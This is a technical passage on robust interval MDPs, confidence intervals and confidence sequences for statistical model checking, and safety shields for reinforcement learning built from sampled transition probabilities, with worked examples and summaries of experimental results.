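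A lower limit of 0 can also keep the upper bound from falling when an adversary picks the probabilities. Suppose the probability of moving from $s_0$ to $s_1$ lies between 0 and 0.02, and the upper vector starts at 1 in $s_0$. In each round the adversary can choose the probability 0, which keeps the process in $s_0$. The upper bound then stays at 1, although staying in $s_0$ forever would be harmless.

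If the probability of every possible transition has a positive lower bound, the adversary can't remove any transitions. Under this constant-support assumption, *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* gives efficient algorithms with a guaranteed stopping rule. Without it, the user has to choose between an efficient method with no reliable stopping rule and a slower one that writes out the underlying game. The paper also reports that two earlier tools for robust models stopped on an unsound criterion, the same mistake that affected ordinary model checkers before 2014.

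Storm and PRISM both accept interval MDPs, but an option that gives sound results for ordinary MDPs may not do so for interval MDPs. A user can avoid relying on the stopping rule by applying the robust operator once more to the final vector. If no entry rises, the vector is an upper bound on the worst-case risk, by the same argument as for optimistic value iteration. This test also works in the example where the upper vector got stuck. If the probabilities at $s_2$ are exact, a vector with the value 0.26 at $s_0$, $s_1$ and $s_2$ passes the test whatever the adversary does at $s_0$.

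### From counts to intervals

To estimate a transition probability, an engineer tries an action $N$ times in a state and counts how often each next state occurs. Suppose one of them occurs $m$ times. The Clopper-Pearson interval with error probability τ consists of the values of $p$ that are reasonably compatible with this count. At its lower end, the chance of seeing $m$ or more occurrences is $\tau/2$. At its upper end, the chance of seeing $m$ or fewer is $\tau/2$. In terms of quantiles of the beta distribution, the two ends are

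$$L = \text{Beta}^{-1}\big(\tfrac{\tau}{2};\, m,\, N-m+1\big), \qquad U = \text{Beta}^{-1}\big(1-\tfrac{\tau}{2};\, m+1,\, N-m\big),$$

with $L = 0$ if $m = 0$ and $U = 1$ if $m = N$. Whatever the true probability is, an interval built this way contains it with probability at least $1-\tau$.

Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, reviewed the methods in simulation tools and found that many produce intervals that miss the true value more often than their stated confidence level allows. The textbook Wald interval is especially bad for safety because it shrinks to the single point 0 when an event never occurs in the sample, as if the event were impossible.

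The Hoeffding bound (also called the Okamoto bound) is sound but needs more samples than necessary. It adds and subtracts $\sqrt{\ln(2/\tau)/(2N)}$ from the estimate regardless of the observed count. Budde and colleagues calculate that estimating a probability to within 0.01 at 95% confidence takes 18,445 samples with the Hoeffding bound and at most 9,701 with Clopper-Pearson. The difference is far larger for rare events.

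If a transition never occurs in $N$ trials, the upper end of the Clopper-Pearson interval solves $(1-U)^N = \tau/2$, so

$$U = 1 - (\tau/2)^{1/N} .$$

With $N = 100$ and $\tau = 0.05$, the upper limit is about 0.036, so a hundred trials in which a transition never occurs can't rule out that it happens once in 28 attempts. Lowering the limit to 0.0001 takes about 37,000 trials, compared with 184 million with the Hoeffding bound.

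Now apply this to the transition that the designer of the five-state model overlooked, from $s_0$ straight to the unsafe state. If all the other probabilities are exact, the worst-case risk falls only slowly as the uneventful trials accumulate:

| Trials without the transition | Upper limit on its probability | Worst-case risk at $s_0$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.036 | 0.999 |
| 10,000 | 0.00037 | 0.93 |
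| 37,000 | 0.0001 | 0.79 |
| 370,000 | 0.00001 | 0.40 |
| 3.7 million | 0.000001 | 0.27 |

The designer needs millions of trials of a single action to get close to 0.25. Far fewer trials are enough for probabilities whose errors aren't magnified by long runs. Suppose the graph is known and 100 trials at $s_2$ lead 10 times to the unsafe state, 60 times to $s_0$ and 30 times to the safe finish. With 95% intervals for each of the three probabilities, the worst-case risk is 0.45, and it falls to 0.27 with 10,000 trials in the same proportions.

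### One confidence level for the whole model

A 95% interval for each transition doesn't give 95% confidence in the whole model, because each interval has its own chance of being wrong. The usual remedy is the union bound, by which the probability of at least one error is at most the sum of the individual error probabilities. For a model with ψ transitions, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues give each interval the error probability τ, so all the intervals are correct together with probability at least $1 - \psi\tau$.

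The number of trials grows only with the logarithm of $1/\tau$. For 1,000 transitions and an overall confidence of 95%, $\tau$ is 0.00005, and lowering the upper limit on an unseen transition's probability to 0.0001 takes 106,000 trials instead of 37,000. However, the engineer has to run these trials for every state and action where such a transition would matter.

The confidence level and the risk limit are separate probabilities. Suppose a shield has a risk limit of 0.01 and the model has a confidence of 95%. In up to 5% of cases the samples are misleading, and the risk then has no guaranteed limit. Before the data are collected, the chance that a given run ends in disaster is therefore guaranteed only to be below 0.06. If the data are misleading, the same error affects every run that uses the shield. A strict risk limit therefore calls for a similarly strict confidence level. For one transition,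 raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% (reducing τ from 0.05 to 0.001) roughly doubles the number of trials.

### When the transition graph is unknown

Samples alone can't rule out an unseen transition, because the upper bound on its probability stays positive however many trials the engineer runs. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* that, without a further assumption, samples can't in general guarantee anything about properties that have no time limit.

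Researchers therefore make one of two assumptions. In the grey-box setting, the graph is known and only the probabilities are unknown. In the black-box setting, the graph is unknown too, but every transition that exists has at least a given probability $p_{\min}$. If the lower limits on the probabilities of the observed next states add up to more than $1 - p_{\min}$, no other transition can exist.

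For an action that always leads to the same next state, this test takes 368 trials with $p_{\min} = 0.01$ and $\tau = 0.05$. For an action with two equally likely next states, it takes about 38,000, because both lower limits have to be very close to 0.5. Testing each absent state separately takes far fewer trials in that case. After 368 trials without an occurrence, the upper limit is below 0.01, so under the assumption the probability must be 0.

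Which assumption is more realistic depends on the system. Kueffner and colleagues consider the minimum probability the weaker requirement because it is one number rather than information about every state. They cite chemical reactions, where bounds on the rates are typically known. They also quote the opposite view, that error rates depend on forces nobody controls, so a positive minimum is hard to justify, while the possible errors may be known. A minimum as high as 0.01 is hard to defend for rare disasters, and lowering it increases the number of trials needed in proportion to $1/p_{\min}$.

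### Sampling until the bounds meet

Statistical model checking estimates a property from simulated or real runs. For a Markov chain, it can count the runs that reach an unsafe state. An MDP also requires a choice of policy, so most methods estimate the transition probabilities and compute bounds from those estimates.

In 2014, Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues proposed a method for unknown transition probabilities alongside their algorithm for exploring known models. The method requires only a minimum transition probability and limits on the numbers of states and actions. According to Kueffner and colleagues, it needs an astronomical number of samples even for toy examples.

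Most later methods assume a known graph. They sample runs, build an interval MDP from the counts, and solve it for lower and upper bounds on the value, repeating with more samples until the bounds are close enough. The width of the final interval includes both statistical uncertainty and numerical error.

Kueffner and colleagues found a flaw in most of these methods. A 95% interval is correct with probability 95% if the number of samples was fixed in advance. The methods instead compute a new interval after each batch, allowing the full error probability each time, and stop when the interval is narrow enough. For a broad class of standard intervals, Kueffner and colleagues prove that if sampling continues indefinitely, the interval is certain to exclude the true value at some point, at least for small error probabilities and some true values. A method might therefore stop when its interval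 is wrong.

The flaw invalidates the published proofs, but it may have done little practical harm. Kueffner and colleagues could not find a case where the existing programs reliably fail, because those programs use the very cautious Hoeffding bound.

Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger had avoided the problem in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (2019). They divided the error budget over the batches, with half for the first, a quarter for the second and so on. This is sound but inefficient, and it works only if the batches grow. Suppose each batch has 100 samples. After $i$ batches, the half-width of the Hoeffding interval is

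$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta) + i \ln 2}{200\, i}} ,$$

where δ is the total error budget. As $i$ grows, this approaches 0.059 and never gets below it, because the budget for each batch shrinks as fast as the evidence accumulates. The 2019 method uses batches that double in size, so its intervals do converge.

### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals $C_1, C_2, \dots$ that are all correct together with the required probability:

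$$\Pr\big[\, p \in C_t \text{ for every } t \,\big] \ge 1 - \delta .$$

With a confidence sequence, the user can look at the data after every sample and stop at any time. One way to build one is to imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets against a candidate value $q$. Before each trial, the gambler uses the earlier trials to assign a probability to each possible outcome. After the trial, the gambler's money is multiplied by the probability assigned to the observed outcome, divided by that outcome's probability under $q$. If $q$ is the true value, the game is fair, and the chance that the money ever exceeds $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. The interval consists of all values of $q$ for which the money has not yet exceeded $1/\delta$.

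For a transition that has never occurred in $N$ trials, the calculation is short. A gambler who starts with no opinion about the probability gives $N$ non-occurrences a combined probability of $1/(N+1)$. Under $q$ their probability is $(1-q)^N$. The sequence therefore excludes $q$ once

$$\frac{1}{(N+1)(1-q)^N} > \frac{1}{\delta} .$$

Because sampling may stop at any time, the upper limit after 100 trials with $\delta = 0.05$ is 0.073, about twice the 0.036 for a fixed number of trials. For the same reason, excluding a probability of 0.0001 takes about 149,000 trials instead of 37,000.

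Kueffner and colleagues also developed a version that tests the whole distribution over next states at once. It bounds the result of a backup directly, so it doesn't divide the error budget among the next states. Because the bounds are valid after every sample, their tool can alternate between sampling and backups. It steers each run towards the actions that currently look best for reaching the target.

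They compared 20 methods across 320 method-model combinations, counting samples relative to the best method for each model. On average, the whole-distribution test needed 1.3 times as many samples as the best method. The best method that still worked in three separate steps needed 5.9 times as many, and their reimplementation of the 2019 method needed 50 times as many. Dividing the error budget better and using Clopper-Pearson intervals thus accounts for a large part of the saving, even without confidence sequences. The models were of moderate size, each run was limited to two minutes, and the whole-distribution test timed out on one model.

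These methods are meant for analysis before deployment. When the target is an unsafe state, they direct the sampling toward it, so the runs have to take place in a simulator or another setting where reaching that state does no harm.

### A shield built from samples

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the 2026 paper by Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, builds a shield from such samples. It keeps the risk budgets of the 2025 method, but now the expected next budget can't exceed the current one under the worst distribution in each set.

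The five-state example with a risk limit of 0.5 shows this effect. With the exact probabilities, an agent that returned from $s_2$ to $s_0$ had a budget of 0.667, enough for the fast action. With the limits from the worst-case backup above, the condition is $0.15 + 0.60\,q' \le 0.5$, so the agent returns with a budget of only 0.583. The fast action also requires a larger budget than before, $0.5 + 0.5 \cdot 0.375 = 0.69$, because the minimal worst-case risk at $s_2$ is now 0.375. The agent can take the fast action only after surviving a second visit to $s_2$, which raises its budget to 0.72.

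One confidence level covers every policy the agent tries, during training and afterwards, because it concerns the model.

The researchers also bound how much reward the shield can cost in a given robust model. If β is the upper bound the shield uses, $\beta^\infty$ the exact worst-case minimal risk and $p$ the risk limit, the loss depends on

$$\epsilon = \frac{\lVert \beta - \beta^\infty \rVert}{\lVert \beta - \beta^\infty \rVert + p - \beta(\text{start})} .$$

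An agent whose total undiscounted reward always lies between $-R$ and $R$ loses at most $2R\epsilon$. If β is accurate to $10^{-6}$ and lies 0.01 below the limit at the start, ε is about 0.0001, so the numerical error reduces the reward by at most about $0.0002R$. A separate term for the difference between the learned and the true model grows with run length. In the experiments, this statistical uncertainty was the limiting factor in the agent's performance.

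They compared four conditions:

| Condition | What the shield starts from |
|---|---|
| Known MDP | the true transition probabilities |
| Point estimates | observed frequencies, treated as exact |
| Robust, known graph | Clopper-Pearson intervals and the true graph |
| Robust, unknown graph | Clopper-Pearson intervals and a minimum probability |

The experiments used two versions each of media streaming, colour bomb and Pacman, with between 10 and 20,000 simulator samples for each state and action. The robust models had an overall confidence of 95%.

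The shields based on point estimates often earned a high reward but frequently failed to meet the safety limit with small and moderate numbers of samples. In the five-state example, for instance, 10 samples at $s_2$ have a 35% chance of not including the transition to the unsafe state. If they don't include it, the estimated risk is 0, and the shield would accept a limit of 0.2 that no policy can meet.

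Both kinds of robust shield stayed within the risk limit wherever they could be built. With few samples they earned less reward, because they had to allow for distributions much worse than the true one. As the number of samples grew, their reward approached that of the known MDP. In the slippery version of Pacman, no robust shield could be built from small samples, because even the safest policy had a worst-case risk above the limit. When the graph was unknown, more samples were needed to rule out other transitions.

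The researchers averaged results over three random seeds and measured safety on only 15 episodes for each. Even if all 45 episodes were safe, the Clopper-Pearson interval would extend to a risk of almost 8%. The experiments therefore can't confirm a strict limit, and the claim that the robust shields are safe depends on the proof. The experiments are better evidence that point estimates fail, since a shield with a small true risk would seldom produce many violations in so few episodes.

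### Learning the probabilities during operation

The robust shield depends on a simulator in which the designer can try every action in every state. Brorholt and colleagues consider an agent that has no simulator and must learn by acting from the initial state, where a mistake may be harmful. They assume that the transition graph is known.

The agent starts with no data. Every 1,000 episodes, the program estimates the transition probabilities from everything the agent has observed, and PRISM computes a new shield. The shield permits an action if the agent can then stay safe for the next 100 steps with probability at least 95%. If no action qualifies, the shield permits those within one percentage point of the safest. A look-ahead of 100 steps needs exactly 100 rounds of value iteration, so the choice of stopping rule doesn't matter. The shield keeps no record of risks already taken, and small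 permitted risks can add up over a run.

Brorholt and colleagues tried three ways to estimate the model:

- A point estimate that adds imaginary observations to every count. With their setting, each possible next state starts with nine, so a rare accident initially looks as likely as any other outcome.
- Hoeffding intervals that contain the true model with 90% confidence.
- Linearly updating intervals, which average a starting interval with the observed frequencies. This was their default.

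Only the Hoeffding intervals have a statistical guarantee for a finite sample. The linearly updating intervals narrow much faster than the evidence justifies. Suppose such an interval initially covers almost all of [0, 1], with a weight of 10 observations, and the transition occurs 999 times in 9,990 trials. The updated interval runs from 0.0999 to 0.1009. The observed frequency has a standard error of 0.003, three times the width of the interval, so the interval will usually miss the true probability.

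For both kinds of interval, the shield can assume the worst probabilities or the best. The default was to assume the worst. The researchers repeated each configuration 100 times in five environments and then used PRISM to calculate the risk of the final policies. The default setting gave these averages:

| Environment | States | Reward | Risk of the final policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 1,665 | 14.89 | 8.3% |
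| Antlion | 400 | 5.27 | 4.5% |
| Sinkholes | 400 | 57.05 | 3.6% |
| Crossroads | 202 | 5.12 | 0.0% |
| Gravity | 2,000 | 8.27 | 3.9% |

Without a shield, the final policy's risk was 40.1% in crossroads and 99.2% in gravity, although the agent received a penalty for every violation. Its rewards were also higher, at 9.57 and 30.35. In gravity, a shield with the true probabilities allowed a reward of 19.86 at a risk of 4.5%. Without knowing these probabilities, the shielded agent earned less than half that reward at a similar risk.

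In the aircraft environment, where the agent has to avoid another plane that changes altitude at random, the shield mostly had to fall back on the least unsafe actions. Because it assumed the worst, the shield also unexpectedly kept the agent on an imperfect route. The agent had found this route early and visited it often, so the intervals along it became narrow. Other routes had wide intervals and therefore looked more dangerous, even if they were safer.

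This happens because a cautious shield blocks actions that the agent has hardly tried as well as actions that are known to be dangerous. To get data on blocked actions, Brorholt and colleagues let the agent ignore the shield in 5% of its steps and pick any action at random. When they restricted these random choices to permitted actions, the agent eventually stopped exploring, and in antlion and gravity it missed better routes.

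Because of the exploration steps, the agent has no safety guarantee during training. In most environments it had about as many violations as an agent whose shield used the true probabilities, and generally fewer than an agent without a shield. But the comparison between the two shields includes the same random steps for both. The Hoeffding intervals could have supported a stronger claim about the model, but they sometimes remained too wide to be useful.

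The look-ahead mattered as much as the estimates. In crossroads, where one road is safe and the other has a higher reward but a delayed risk, shields with a look-ahead of up to 75 steps let the agent choose the risky road, with a 40.1% chance of disaster. With a look-ahead of 100 steps or more, the agent chose the safe road. In gravity, increasing the look-ahead from 6 to 200 steps reduced the risk from 47.1% to 1.5% and the reward from 24.61 to 1.24.
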